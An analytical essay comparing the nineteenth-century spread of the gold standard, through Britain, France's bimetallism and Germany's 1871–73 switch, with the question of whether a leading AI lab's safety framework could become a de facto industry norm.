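# The spread of the gold standard and whether one AI lab's safety standard could become the industry norm

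## What is being compared?

The gold standard was a monetary system in which a government defined its currency as a fixed weight of gold and exchanged currency and gold for each other on demand. Britain had used it for generations before most other trading countries adopted it between 1871 and 1913. No treaty required them to adopt it. Each government made its own decision but took into account what its trading partners had chosen.

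Since 2023, a dozen of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers, or "labs" for short) have published safety frameworks. These are policies on how a lab will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A few recent laws require large labs to publish such a policy, but the labs still largely decide what goes into it. One hope is that a leading lab could adopt a strict standard and that the others would then follow because staying out puts them at a disadvantage, as staying off gold came to do for countries. Whether that is plausible depends on how each system works, and the gold standard is probably the less familiar of the two.

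### Money on a metal standard

In an encyclopedia entry on the gold standard, the economist Lawrence Officer sets out the rules that a country on gold had to follow. The law fixed the weight of gold in the currency unit, and anyone could take any amount of gold to the mint and exchange it for coin at that rate. Gold coin was legal tender for debts of any size. People were also free to hold gold and melt down coins. These rules kept the price of gold close to the mint's price, because nobody would sell gold for less than the mint gave or pay much more when they could get it by melting coins.

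Gold coin made up only 17 percent of the money supply in eleven major countries in 1885 and 10 percent in 1913, according to figures Officer cites. Most of the rest was banknotes and bank deposits. Convertibility, the right to exchange paper money for gold at the official rate, tied the two together. So a gold standard was mostly a promise, and it worked as long as people believed that the government or central bank would keep it.

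Two countries that both kept the promise had a nearly fixed exchange rate, whether or not they had ever discussed one. The British sovereign, the one-pound coin, contained 7.32238 grams of pure gold, and the US dollar stood for 1.50463 grams, so a pound was worth about $4.87 in gold. This figure is known as the mint parity. If a New York merchant owed money in London and the banks charged $4.95 for a pound, the merchant could do better by turning dollars into gold, shipping it and having it coined into pounds. That cost $4.87 a pound plus freight, insurance and some lost interest, which Officer puts at about 0.66 percent in the 1880s. Shipping gold out of the United States was therefore profitable when the pound rose above roughly $4.90, and shipping it in was profitable when the pound fell below roughly $4.83. Dealers who did so pushed the rate back inside these limits, the "gold points".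 The band between them was 1.4 percent wide in the 1880s and 1.1 percent wide by 1911–14; between France and Britain it was about 0.8 percent. This required both governments to hold their gold price and to let gold cross the border freely.

A silver standard worked the same way, with silver in place of gold. Two silver countries also had a nearly fixed exchange rate, but the rate between a gold country and a silver country moved with the market price of silver in gold. If a country was on paper, meaning that its government and banks did not redeem their notes in specie (gold or silver coin), its currency had no fixed value in either metal.

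Until 1873, France had a mixed system called bimetallism, in which the mint coined both metals freely and both were legal tender at a fixed ratio. A French law of 1803 priced a kilogram of coin silver at 200 francs and a kilogram of coin gold at 3,100, a ratio of 15½ to 1. If the market ratio is 16 to 1, a dealer can have 15½ kilograms of silver struck into 3,100 francs, swap these at face value for gold coins weighing one kilogram, melt the gold and sell it abroad for 16 kilograms of silver. The profit is about 3 percent before costs, and dealers can repeat the trade until the gold coins have gone. This is Gresham's law, usually put as "bad money drives out good". When the law makes two moneys exchangeable at a fixed rate, the one it overvalues stays in use and the other disappears. At a market ratio of 15 to 1, the reverse trade is profitable and silver disappears. Gold tended to leave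 France in the first half of the nineteenth century, and silver left after the Californian gold discoveries made gold cheaper. As Officer notes, a country that was legally bimetallic therefore usually had only one of the metals in circulation.

### What a safety framework contains

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than a hundred experts, defines a safety framework as a set of protocols specifying what a developer will do when its systems reach predefined thresholds. These frameworks are usually built from if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or even development until they are.

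Biological weapons are the standard example, and almost every framework covers them in some way. The February 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection. A model reaches one of these thresholds if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in force since July, as the current policy.

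To find out whether a model has crossed that line, the lab runs evaluations, which are systematic tests of what the model can do. Ideally, one group of novices would try to make the weapon with some equipment and the model, a second group would try with the equipment alone, and the lab would compare the results. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers approximate it. They might give volunteers a laboratory task of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive, or they might just ask the model questions about biology, which was the most common method in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer. The quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but passing them is only weak evidence that a model has reached it.

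Anthropic has had difficulty telling whether its models are over the line that calls for safeguards. Announcing the February version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that these tests don't establish that the risk is high either. It also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The lab says that when it cannot tell whether a model is over the line, it applies the safeguards as a precaution.

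Safeguards are the measures on the "then" side. For this threshold they include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), controls on who may use the model without that screening, payments to outsiders who find ways around the screening, and security for the model's weights. Anyone who steals the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic put these safeguards into effect in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable.

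The binding part of an if-then commitment is what the developer must do when the safeguards are not ready. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, a developer that cannot put them in place should not release the model or even store it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy contained such a commitment, to pause development and deployment. The February 2026 version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says there that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

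### Form, content and conduct

The number of labs that have "adopted" a safety framework depends a good deal on what "adopted" means. A lab may adopt the form by having a document, or the content by including thresholds and safeguards like those of other labs. It may also match other labs in conduct, by acting as they do when a model crosses a threshold.

Counted by form, twelve companies had frontier AI safety policies at the end of 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which helped originate the idea of such policies, found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but has no biological-weapons threshold.

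Even labs that agree on the danger have set different thresholds for it. OpenAI's "High" level for biology depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's depends on whether a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Both resemble Anthropic's threshold, and presumably the three labs would often reach the same verdict on the same model. But the definitions have no common unit, as the sovereign and the dollar had in grams of gold, and nobody could tell from the texts alone that a model over one threshold is over the others.

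Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the content directly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, since those industries have had decades to develop their practice. The spread matters more here, as does the finding that a lab that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent. Labs that have copied the idea of a framework from one another have evidently not copied the strongest parts.

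Conduct is harder to see, and Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) offers limited evidence from earlier promises. It cites a study in which AI companies kept their voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. One reason may be that outsiders can look for a watermark but cannot look inside a lab's servers.

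Monetary standards had the same layers. A parliament could pass a gold law while banks refused to pay out gold, so Officer counts a country as on the gold standard only if gold was its main metal in practice, the law restricted silver, and holders of notes could exchange them for specie. Argentina's banks began exchanging notes for metal in 1883 under a recent currency law, but stopped after 17 months. A historian who looked only at laws would record Argentina as on a metal standard well after the banks had stopped.

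### The proposition

A standard has a network effect when the gain from using it grows as more of one's partners use it. For example, the steady exchange rate between gold currencies was worth more to a country the more of its trade went to other gold countries. In a simple model, let *s* be the share of a country's trade that it does with gold countries, *b* the yearly gain it would have if all its partners were on gold, and *c* the yearly cost of being on gold. If the gain rises in proportion to *s*, joining is worthwhile when *b* × *s* is greater than *c*, that is, when *s* is greater than *c*/*b*.

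If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, to use invented numbers, a country joins once more than 40 percent of its trade is with gold countries. A leader that accounts for 25 percent of every other country's trade attracts nobody, however long it waits. But if a second country with 20 percent joins for reasons of its own, the share rises to 45 percent and all the rest gain by following. Tipping happens when enough others have adopted the standard that the hold-outs do better to adopt it too. Lock-in may follow, meaning that a country leaving the standard on its own would be worse off than if it stayed, even if some other standard would serve everyone better.

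The proposition to test is that labs are in a similar position: if a large enough lab adopts a safety standard, other labs will be at a disadvantage if they don't follow, and the standard will become a de facto norm, which nearly all firms follow although no law requires it. Anthropic's chief executive argues for something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's responsible practices induce others to match them, and holds that this works better for the leading company, which can pull the rest up "with more force". His main example is hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

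This claim is about competition for reputation, though, which is not obviously a network effect. A country on gold gained when its neighbour joined, whereas a lab that attracts recruits by being unusually careful may lose some of that advantage once its rivals are equally careful. The pull Amodei describes could still be strong, but it may not grow with each new adopter, and tipping depends on that growth.

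The proposition holds only if there is a gain from matching. If *b* is zero in the model, no leader is big enough, because *s* is multiplied by zero. The leader must also be large enough, which depends partly on the cost of the standard. Doubling *c* in the example raises the required share from 40 percent to 80 percent. For labs, it is unclear whether share should be measured by customers, researchers, computing power or something else.

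Others must also be able to check whether a lab has adopted the standard, or it could get the benefits without meeting the requirements. Under the gold standard, anyone with scales could weigh a sovereign, and anyone with a banknote could ask for gold. But checking a lab's conduct requires access that the lab controls. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero even on the involvement of internal auditors. Amodei reports, though, that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who have access much like an employee's.

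## Why did so few countries follow Britain before 1870?

Britain came to have a gold standard without planning to. In 1717 the Treasury asked Isaac Newton, who ran the Mint, how to stop people melting down and exporting silver coins. The government followed only part of his advice, and silver kept leaving, which left the country with gold.

### A half-finished correction

The guinea, then the main gold coin, passed for 21 shillings and 6 pence in silver. Newton (1717) calculated in *Response to an order to report on gold and silver coin in Britain* that, at that price, a pound of gold was worth about 15.6 pounds of silver in England. It was worth 15 in France, about 12 in India, and 9 or 10 in China and Japan. A merchant could take 15 pounds of English silver to France, exchange it for a pound of gold, and have it coined in London into guineas worth 15.6 pounds of silver. Newton put the profit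 at almost 4 percent and thought it explained why the Mint had coined so much gold and so little foreign silver in the previous 16 years.

Newton wrote that the government would need to take 10 or 12 pence off the guinea to bring the English price of gold into line with the rest of Europe. He suggested that it might start with 6 pence and see what happened. The government cut the guinea by 6 pence, to 21 shillings, and left it there. The English ratio was now about 15.2, so importing gold was still profitable and silver continued to leave. *The Industrial Revolution*, a history of the English economy, blames Newton's calculations, and Officer also calls the 1717 ratio a mistake. But Newton's report contains roughly the right figure, and the problem seems to be that the government never made the rest of the cut.

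The law was slow to reflect Britain's use of gold. Parliament restricted silver as legal tender in 1774, and the government stopped coining it in 1798. The Bank of England had already stopped redeeming its notes in gold in 1797, during the wars with France. Parliament formally adopted the gold standard in 1816, but the Bank did not resume payments in gold until 1821. *A New World Order* (Meissner, 2002), a study of why countries joined the gold standard when they did, reports that one of the arguments for choosing gold in 1816 was that Britain had been using it for almost a century.

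A country on gold still needs small change. A gold shilling would have contained less than 0.4 grams of gold, too little to handle, but people will melt full-value silver coins whenever the price of silver rises. Britain solved this in 1816 with token silver coins, whose metal was worth less than their face value. *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange*, by the Victorian economist W. S. Jevons, explains that these coins were light enough that their silver was in no danger of becoming worth more than their face value. The silver was worth 7.5 percent less than face value, and nobody had to accept more than £2 of the coins in one payment.

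A forger can make token coins from real silver and keep the difference between their face value and the value of the metal. The economic historian Angela Redish therefore gives a large role to new minting technology, which produced tokens that forgers could not copy. The importance of steam-powered presses to this advance is disputed. *Steam, hot air and small change*, which draws on the commercial tokens of 1787–97, argues that good, consistent engraving and a system for withdrawing worn coins mattered more than the source of power.

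Whichever account is right, coining technology does not explain why other countries waited until the 1870s. The United States had token silver coins from 1853, and France and three of its neighbours agreed on them in 1865, but all of these countries kept bimetallism in law.

### Half a century with few followers

Britain's experience suggests that a large trading economy can't pull others onto its standard by size alone. Britain was the world's leading trader and lender in the fifty years after 1821, yet by Meissner's count only Australia, Canada and Portugal were also on gold in 1870. All three had joined between 1852 and 1854. Australia and Canada were British colonies. Portugal did much of its trade with Britain, but it also had a powerful class of debtors, who liked gold because they expected it to lose value.

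Other lists of gold-standard countries are slightly longer. The Royal Commission on International Coinage, which advised the British government in 1868, also included Turkey and Brazil. Officer, who counts a country only if holders of its notes could actually exchange them for metal, dates Turkey's gold standard from 1881 and Brazil's from 1888, but he includes Argentina from 1867 to 1876. Even with these additions, few countries had followed Britain before 1870.

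The United States is a more awkward case because it was bimetallic in law but effectively on gold from 1834 until it switched to paper money during the Civil War. It moved to gold much as Britain had, through a change in the mint price. In 1834 Congress made gold coins lighter, which made gold worth about 16 times as much as silver at the American mint, compared with 15½ times at the French one, and gold became the main coin. That change is enough to explain why this large economy ended up on the same metal as its main trading partner.

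During the 1850s, several bimetallic states in Europe even stopped using gold as money because they feared newly mined gold would drive out their silver.

### The link through France

A silver country could have a steady exchange rate with Britain without giving up silver, because France minted both metals at a fixed ratio of 15½ to 1. When silver became cheap relative to gold, dealers brought it to the Paris mint and took gold coins away. This removed silver from the world market and added gold to it, which pushed the market ratio back towards the French one. When gold became cheap, they did the opposite. Wiegand (2023), in an article for the IMF, describes France as a stabilizer for the whole system that absorbed changes in the supply of either metal by changing the mix of its own coins, while exchange rates between gold and silver currencies stayed almost fixed.

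A debt in pounds therefore cost a merchant in Hamburg, which was on silver, nearly the same from one year to the next. Investors also seem to have trusted the arrangement, since research that Wiegand cites found that they treated gold and silver assets as almost perfect substitutes.

This changes the result of the simple model of network effects, where a possible gain of 10 and a cost of 4 put the required share of trade at 40 percent. Suppose that 8 of those 10 units come from having a steady exchange rate, and that the country already has one through France. Joining gold can then add only 2, while the cost is still 4, so the required share rises to 200 percent. The country would not join even if all its partners were on gold, so a doubling of Britain's share of world trade would not have changed its decision.

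The remaining gain was small. Meissner notes that exchange rates between gold, silver and bimetallic countries moved very little in the 1860s, and suggests that governments may have been more concerned with the brokers' fees people paid to change one metal into the other. Samuel Ruggles, an American campaigner for a common coinage, believed that Europe had at least 5,000 money-changers and employees, and estimated that even 2,000 of them, earning only $1,000 each, would cost commerce $2 million a year. These figures cover every kind of foreign coin, so the part due to having two metals must have been smaller.

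### What the gold discoveries changed

Gold discoveries in California and Australia around 1850 raised the world's gold production about fivefold. Yet the market ratio of gold to silver prices changed by less than 3 percent, from an average of 15.81 to 1 in the seventeen years before 1850 to 15.40 to 1 in the next seventeen. The link between the two metals held because France took in the gold and let its silver go. Gold rose from less than 30 percent of French coin around 1850 to more than 85 percent in the mid-1860s, according to the IMF article.

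People who needed change were the first to notice that the franc, a silver coin, was disappearing. *France and the Latin Union* describes how Switzerland, which also used francs, kept its small coins at home by putting less silver in them. The lighter Swiss coins then turned up in France, and in 1864 the French government told its offices to refuse them. In 1865 France, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland signed a treaty that set common rules for their coins and created the Latin Monetary Union. The other three countries wanted to switch to gold alone, which the French delegates called logical but premature.

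There was a larger problem behind the shortage of change. France could steady the price of silver in gold only while it had silver coins to give up. If those ran out, France would in effect be a gold country, nothing would hold the two metals' relative price steady, and every silver country's exchange rate with Britain and France would fluctuate. Wiegand reports that this worried the German states in particular, most of which were on silver. So silver countries had a reason to consider gold in the 1860s because the French link might fail. Trade with Britain does not explain their interest, since Britain had been just as large a trading partner, relative to the rest, when hardly any country was interested in gold.

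The pressure then eased as silver became cheaper from 1866. French mints struck 54 million francs' worth of large silver coins in 1867, up from less than 200,000 francs' worth the year before.

### The Paris conference of 1867

In June 1867, during the Universal Exposition, Napoleon III brought delegates from about twenty countries to Paris to discuss a common coinage. Few of the countries were on gold, but the delegates unanimously rejected a silver standard and voted for gold with only the Netherlands against, on the understanding that each state could keep silver for the time being. Gold was plentiful by then and easier to carry in large sums, and many people saw it as the money of advanced economies. Félix Esquirou de Parieu, the French official who managed the conference, also argued that adopting gold would strengthen ties with Britain and Germany. The Dutch banker Mees objected, without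 support from the rest of the conference, that if every country adopted gold, silver would be reduced to small change and gold would become more expensive.

The delegates also wanted coins that people could use across borders. They chose the French five-franc gold piece as the unit, and France was to issue a new 25-franc coin. The United States would make its dollar 3.5 percent lighter, so that five dollars equalled 25 francs, and Britain would reduce the value of the sovereign by about two pence, or less than 1 percent. The 25-franc coin, the five-dollar coin and the sovereign would then have been interchangeable.

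The British delegates voted for gold, but partway through the conference they read out a statement explaining their position. They said they had been able to support the resolutions so far because "their principles agreed with the system now in force in England". But their government would not take the lead in changing its own coins until public opinion favoured it and someone had proved beyond dispute that the new system was better. This should not have surprised the Americans, who had sent an envoy to London in 1857 to arrange a common coinage and had failed.

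Voting for gold required nothing of Britain, and each country that adopted it would make British trade a little easier. Changing the sovereign, however, would have meant recoinage and an argument at home. Meissner suggests that British policymakers may have thought they could avoid both, because Britain was important enough in trade and finance to draw others towards its own system and still get the benefits of harmonization. They also doubted that a link with the continent was worth much to a country that already had a gold-using empire. Britain therefore stood to gain if other countries followed it, but not enough to change its own coinage to make following easier.

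Several other delegates said their countries would act only if others did. Norway's main trading partner was Germany, so its decision would depend on the north German states. Portugal would alter its gold coins if Britain altered its own. A Dutch delegate conceded that the Netherlands would have to follow if its neighbours reached an agreement. The delegates understood network effects, though they didn't have the term. But a country that will move only after its neighbours cannot start the change, and Britain, which everyone was watching, saw no need to move.

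The same argument divided the US Senate's finance committee, whose reports appear in *International Coinage*, by Sherman, Morgan and Ruggles (1868). Senator John Sherman wanted Congress to adopt the Paris plan at once and expected Britain would then adjust the sovereign out of self-interest. Senator Edwin Morgan replied that American trade with Britain was nine times as large as trade with France, and that it would be a serious error to adopt French weights without assurance that Britain would follow. The plan would also have made the dollar 3.5 percent lighter, cutting the value of the public debt by $90 million, so Sherman's committee proposed to compensate the creditors. The committee then postponed its bill to the next session, and Congress did not take it up.

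The conference had no power to bind governments, and its closing resolution expressed the hope that they would sign treaties. In 1868 the Royal Commission agreed that a single gold standard, which Britain already had, was best, but it would not tie the sovereign to the 25-franc piece. In 1869 the British Chancellor of the Exchequer told France that a common coin was hopeless until France gave up bimetallism. An official French commission voted 17 to 6 for gold that summer, despite strong opposition from the Bank of France. But if France stopped coining silver, the price of silver would fall and France would take a loss on the silver coins it still had, so it left the law unchanged.

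Britain's refusal prevented a common coinage. A common coinage might have made gold more attractive, but a country could adopt gold without matching anyone's coin weights, and many did in the 1870s. The larger obstacle was that silver countries could already trade with Britain on steady terms, and could continue to do so for as long as France kept both metals. In June 1870, a month before it went to war with France, Prussia appointed a commission to work out how the German states could move to gold.

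## Why did Germany's switch set off a chain of others?

Germany stopped coining silver in July 1871 and put its new currency, the mark, on gold two years later. France could have kept gold and silver currencies linked by taking in the silver that Germany no longer wanted, but in September 1873 it limited its own silver coinage. After that nobody held up the price of silver, and the currency of any country still on silver fell against the pound, the mark and the franc.

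### The fear of being left on silver

Germans debated a switch to gold decades before they made it. From 1828 the head of Berlin's statistical office, J. G. Hoffmann, argued that gold cost less to process, store and transport than silver of the same value. The Munich economist Friedrich von Hermann replied in 1834 that switching would cost far more than it saved, and the German states stayed on silver.

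*Destabilizing the Global Monetary System* (Wiegand 2019) uses German writings of the time to show how the gold discoveries around 1850 changed the debate over gold and silver. Some prominent economists expected gold to lose value and advised gold countries to move to silver. Adolf Soetbeer, a self-taught scholar from Hamburg, predicted in 1852 that gold would hold its value because France would take in the new gold and give up its silver five-franc pieces. He was right, but France's loss of silver threatened the French link that kept German exchange rates steady.

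In 1861 Soetbeer called for Germany to adopt gold quickly. Each country that leaves silver melts and sells its coins, which lowers the price of silver for the next country to sell. The first to move, he wrote, "would sacrifice less than those who hesitate". A network effect gives a country a reason to wait for its partners, but in Soetbeer's argument a country that expects its partners to adopt gold eventually has a reason to switch before they do, because switching costs more once they have sold their silver.

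German business opinion took several years to shift toward gold. *Pictures of a Revolution* (Wiegand 2022) follows the debates of the Handelstag, the national assembly of German chambers of commerce. In 1861 only the delegate from Brunswick pressed for gold, and Soetbeer himself advised the meeting not to take up the question yet. By 1868 every chamber except Berlin's approved in principle a resolution for gold currencies, and the delegates voted 75 to 37 for a standard based "exclusively" on gold, which ruled out bimetallism. They do not seem to have been trying to match their neighbours. All the Bavarian delegates voted for gold, though Bavaria was far from any gold country, and chambers along the French and Belgian borders did not especially favour bimetallism. Wiegand suggests that this was because the French link between gold and silver already gave them steady exchange rates with everyone.

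They were worried about losing that link. John Prince Smith, who headed the German economists' association, warned in 1869 that Germany would soon find itself in "disadvantageous isolation" on silver, and that escaping would require a greater sacrifice the longer it waited. Soetbeer wrote the same year that Britain, France and the United States would all count and pay in gold, and that silver would be just another commodity to them.

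The fear turned out to be mistaken, but it was reasonable in 1868. Wiegand tested it by making forecasts from only the gold and silver production figures available at the time. In simple projections starting from the late 1860s, gold drove silver out of France within 12 to 15 years. Even in a projection more favourable to bimetallism, which treated the gold rushes as a one-off, gold rose to well over 90 percent of French coin and stayed there for years. Hardly anyone had forecast that new mines in the American West would produce a great deal of silver in the 1870s. Many experts also believed that two metals could not circulate together for long in any case, so the danger must have looked even greater to them.

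### Nowhere to put the silver

Even so, the German states took only preparatory steps in the 1860s. Wiegand doubts two common explanations for this: that they could not afford the gold until they had beaten France and made it pay, and that they had no common government until 1871. The United States had moved to gold in 1834 just by changing its mint ratio. The Netherlands switched to silver in 1847 by giving people paper certificates for their gold coins, selling the gold for silver, and redeeming the certificates once it had minted the new coins. The North German Federation, set up in 1867, already had authority over money and covered three-quarters of the population of the later empire.

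The harder problem was getting rid of the old silver coins. Ludwig Bamberger, a banker and liberal politician, said in 1871 that the difficulty had never been where to find the gold but "where to put the silver". Only France would take so much silver at a fixed price. Prince Smith expected France to stop at the first sign of a German sale, leaving Germany stuck on silver without the French link, which the reformers wanted to avoid.

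Wiegand's figures show why they had to take this possibility seriously. Silver's share of French coin was lowest in 1866, at about 14 percent. It would have risen to about 35 percent if Germany had joined France on bimetallism, and to about 47 percent if Germany had gone to gold. France had so far been unwilling to take a loss on its silver to get rid of the last 14 percent. But if Germany went to gold, taking the same loss would keep silver from becoming almost half of France's coin. A small silver country could have switched without giving France much reason to react. Germany was large enough to provoke a response, which made moving first riskier.

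### What the war changed

France and Prussia went to war in July 1870. In September, after the Germans had captured Napoleon III, Bamberger met Rudolf Delbrück, the official to whom Bismarck left most monetary questions. They agreed that the victory would also give Germany its gold currency.

The peace treaty of May 1871 required France to pay an indemnity of more than 20 percent of its GDP, according to the IMF article, and German troops were to stay in France until it had paid. France could pay in silver coin. If it had closed its mint to silver, the price of silver would have fallen and the coin it was paying with would have lost value, which might have prolonged the occupation. France therefore could not easily retaliate against a German reform until it had paid the indemnity.

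The Berlin mint stopped coining silver on 3 July 1871, and within weeks the German government was buying gold in London. A law of December 1871 authorised gold coins and valued gold at 15½ times silver, as in France, but left open whether gold would be the only standard. From early 1872 the federal and state governments put the coins into circulation by spending the indemnity. The Reichstag, the federal parliament, did not pass the law that based the mark on gold alone until July 1873.

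Bamberger and others had urged the governments to exchange the new gold for old silver coins. The governments spent it instead, mostly on paying off state debts, on the army and on civilian projects, so the gold went into circulation on top of the silver. Germany therefore still had most of its silver to sell when France was free to act again.

### Why gold and not both metals

Germany could instead have joined France on bimetallism, as Prince Smith and the senior official Otto Michaelis preferred. Wiegand treats the decision as a game in which Germany moves first and France then decides whether to keep both metals. The outcomes for Germany are roughly these:

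| Germany chooses | France keeps both metals | France goes to gold |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | Steady exchange rates, by way of France | Germany is isolated on silver |
| Both metals | Steady exchange rates | Germany loses its gold and is isolated on silver |
| Gold | Steady exchange rates | Silver falls in price, but Germany is on gold with Britain and France |

If France kept both metals, Germany's choice mattered little, apart from which coins Germans would carry. If France went to gold, Germany would avoid isolation only if it was already on gold. Bimetallism would not have protected Germany, because it had only about a third as much coin as France, and British and French demand for gold would have drained all the gold it had. Gold was therefore about as good as the alternatives if France kept both metals, and better if France switched.

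Germany would probably have been better off if it and France had both kept using gold and silver than if both had switched to gold, since it would not have had to sell its silver at a loss. But this would have required France to keep its mint open to silver for decades, just after losing a war to Germany. Bamberger thought any such arrangement foolish. He later wrote that signing a currency treaty with a country meant obliging it never to have a war, a revolution or perhaps a failed harvest.

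Wiegand describes Germany's position as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side leaves because it cannot trust the other to stay. This fits Germany better than France. By Wiegand's own estimate, France's behaviour in 1873 is consistent with wanting a joint arrangement only if it would have accepted coinage that was 35 percent silver but not 47 percent, which is a narrow range. The dilemma is also a reconstruction, so it shows that gold was a sensible choice but not that German officials reasoned this way.

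### September 1873

The last instalment of the indemnity was due in March 1875, but France raised the money early with two enormous bond issues and finished paying on 5 September 1873. The next day it limited how much silver people could have coined. Later that year, Delbrück told the Reichstag that the German government would have taken different measures if it had known six months earlier that the money would come so soon.

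Soetbeer may have been right that the first seller loses least, but Germany had been the first to decide and had barely begun to sell. By the end of the decade, silver had lost almost 20 percent of its value against gold. The Reichsbank, the new central bank, made heavy losses on what it sold and stopped selling in 1879, with little more than half the silver gone.

France did not have to do this. Flandreau (1996), in *The French Crime of 1873*, argued that bimetallism might have survived, and most later work on the question starts from his model. Meissner (2015), in *The Limits of Bimetallism*, quotes the model's estimates for the 1850s and 1860s. Gold countries accounted for 37 percent of world demand for monetary metal, silver countries for 39 percent, and France and the other bimetallic countries, which would take either metal, for the remaining 24 percent. If gold makes up between 37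 and 61 percent of the world's stock of the two metals, valued at 15½ to 1, the gold countries and the silver countries can all have what they need, and France holds some of each metal. If gold's share is below 37 percent, France has no gold left, and if it is above 61 percent, France has no silver. In both cases France can no longer keep the ratio between the two metals' prices steady.

Germany's switch moved about 8 points of demand from silver to gold, so the range became roughly 45 to 69 percent. Flandreau's figures imply that gold was about 57 percent of the stock in 1873, well inside the new range. France would have ended up with much more silver, but it would still have had both metals and could have kept exchanging them at the old ratio.

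Wiegand re-estimated the model and added the other countries that moved to gold in the 1870s. Gold would have fallen from 87 percent of French coin to 56 percent after the German reform, 49 percent after the Dutch reform and 37 percent after the American return to gold. Oppers (1996), in *Was the worldwide shift to gold inevitable?*, used a different model and also found the French restriction unnecessary, but thought that continued silver coinage would have reduced gold's share "only marginally". Wiegand's estimates imply that France would have had to accept more silver than Oppers thought, but both found that it could have kept both metals.

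Meissner reached a different answer, mainly because he used different data. He agreed that Germany's switch alone could not have destroyed bimetallism, but concluded that it would have become unworkable by about 1875 once the other countries moved too. His figures put gold at about 44 percent of the world stock in 1873, already at the bottom of the range in which bimetallism could survive after the German reform, so any further switch to gold would have made it unworkable in France. Wiegand objects that Meissner combined new estimates of the stock with demand figures that Flandreau had fitted to different stock estimates. For the late 1860s, this combination implies that France had almost no gold coin, when gold was in fact nearly 90 percent of its coin. This looks like a serious problem for Meissner's result. Meissner says that he could not re-estimate the model and that, with Flandreau's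 figures for the stock, bimetallism would have lasted at least through 1885.

### Why France closed the door

If France could have carried on as before, its decision to limit silver coinage needs another explanation, and historians have offered several. In 1944 Jacques Mertens pointed to nervousness about the price of silver as Germany began selling it. Oppers thought France could have taken in so much silver coin but was unwilling to. Flandreau suspected that France was retaliating, since limiting silver coinage made Germany's reform more expensive.

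France acted the day after it finished paying, which was the first day it could act for any reason without putting its payments at risk. The timing therefore fits retaliation and the other two explanations equally well.

How France presented the decision is more informative. The French Treasury described the limits as temporary and said it could lift them once the excessive inflow of silver stopped. The Belgian government asked parliament for the power to limit or forbid the coining of five-franc silver pieces, but only until July 1875. It expected to coin more than 100 million francs' worth in 1873 even with a limit in place, so silver really was flowing in. These measures look more like an attempt to keep German silver out, and perhaps to make Germany reconsider, than a settled plan to adopt gold, though this evidence doesn't rule out spite as a motive.

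Another explanation, which the IMF article credits to the economist François Velde, is that France now risked being isolated on silver, as Germany had feared for itself in the 1860s. American mines were producing more silver, and other countries might follow Germany and send their old coins to Paris. Wiegand adds that at the end of 1873 silver was only 17 percent of French coin, and Germany still held more of it than France did. If France thought it might have to give up silver one day, it would lose least by doing so at once, while most of the loss would fall on Germany. After a few years of buying German silver, France would have borne most of the loss instead. Wiegand says that this is speculative and needs support from the archives. It is still the most persuasive explanation, because it accounts for the hurry without assuming that the French acted against their own interests.

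Investors in the early 1870s showed no sign of expecting silver to fall, judging by the prices of Indian government bonds, some of which were payable in gold and others in silver. According to research by Flandreau and Kim Oosterlinck, which both Meissner and Wiegand cite, investors gave up on bimetallism only in 1875. France stopped coining silver altogether in 1876.

### How the others followed

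In the earlier model of network effects, adopting gold was not worthwhile while the French link held, even for a country whose trading partners were all on gold. Without that link, a silver country could get steady exchange rates with gold countries only by joining them, and the share of its trade with them needed to make switching worthwhile fell back to 40 percent. The price of silver was also falling, as Soetbeer had expected, so a country's old coins lost value while it waited. A silver country that traded mainly with Britain and Germany now had good reason to switch soon.

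Some countries, though, moved before France did. By Meissner's account, Sweden, Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands decided to give up silver in late 1872 or early 1873, when France was still buying it freely. Germany was an important trading partner for these countries, and the main one for Norway. They could also sell silver at the old price while the indemnity kept the French mint open, and the IMF article says they did. So the German reform was enough to make some of Germany's neighbours switch, probably because they doubted that France would keep both metals for much longer. The French decision then confirmed that doubt and made it hard for any country to return to silver.

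France's partners in the Latin Monetary Union had less choice. Under the treaty of 1865, anyone could have silver five-franc pieces coined without limit in any of the four member countries, according to *France and the Latin Union*. If France had restricted coinage alone, dealers could have taken their silver to Brussels. Belgium, Italy and Switzerland joined France in limiting coinage in January 1874.

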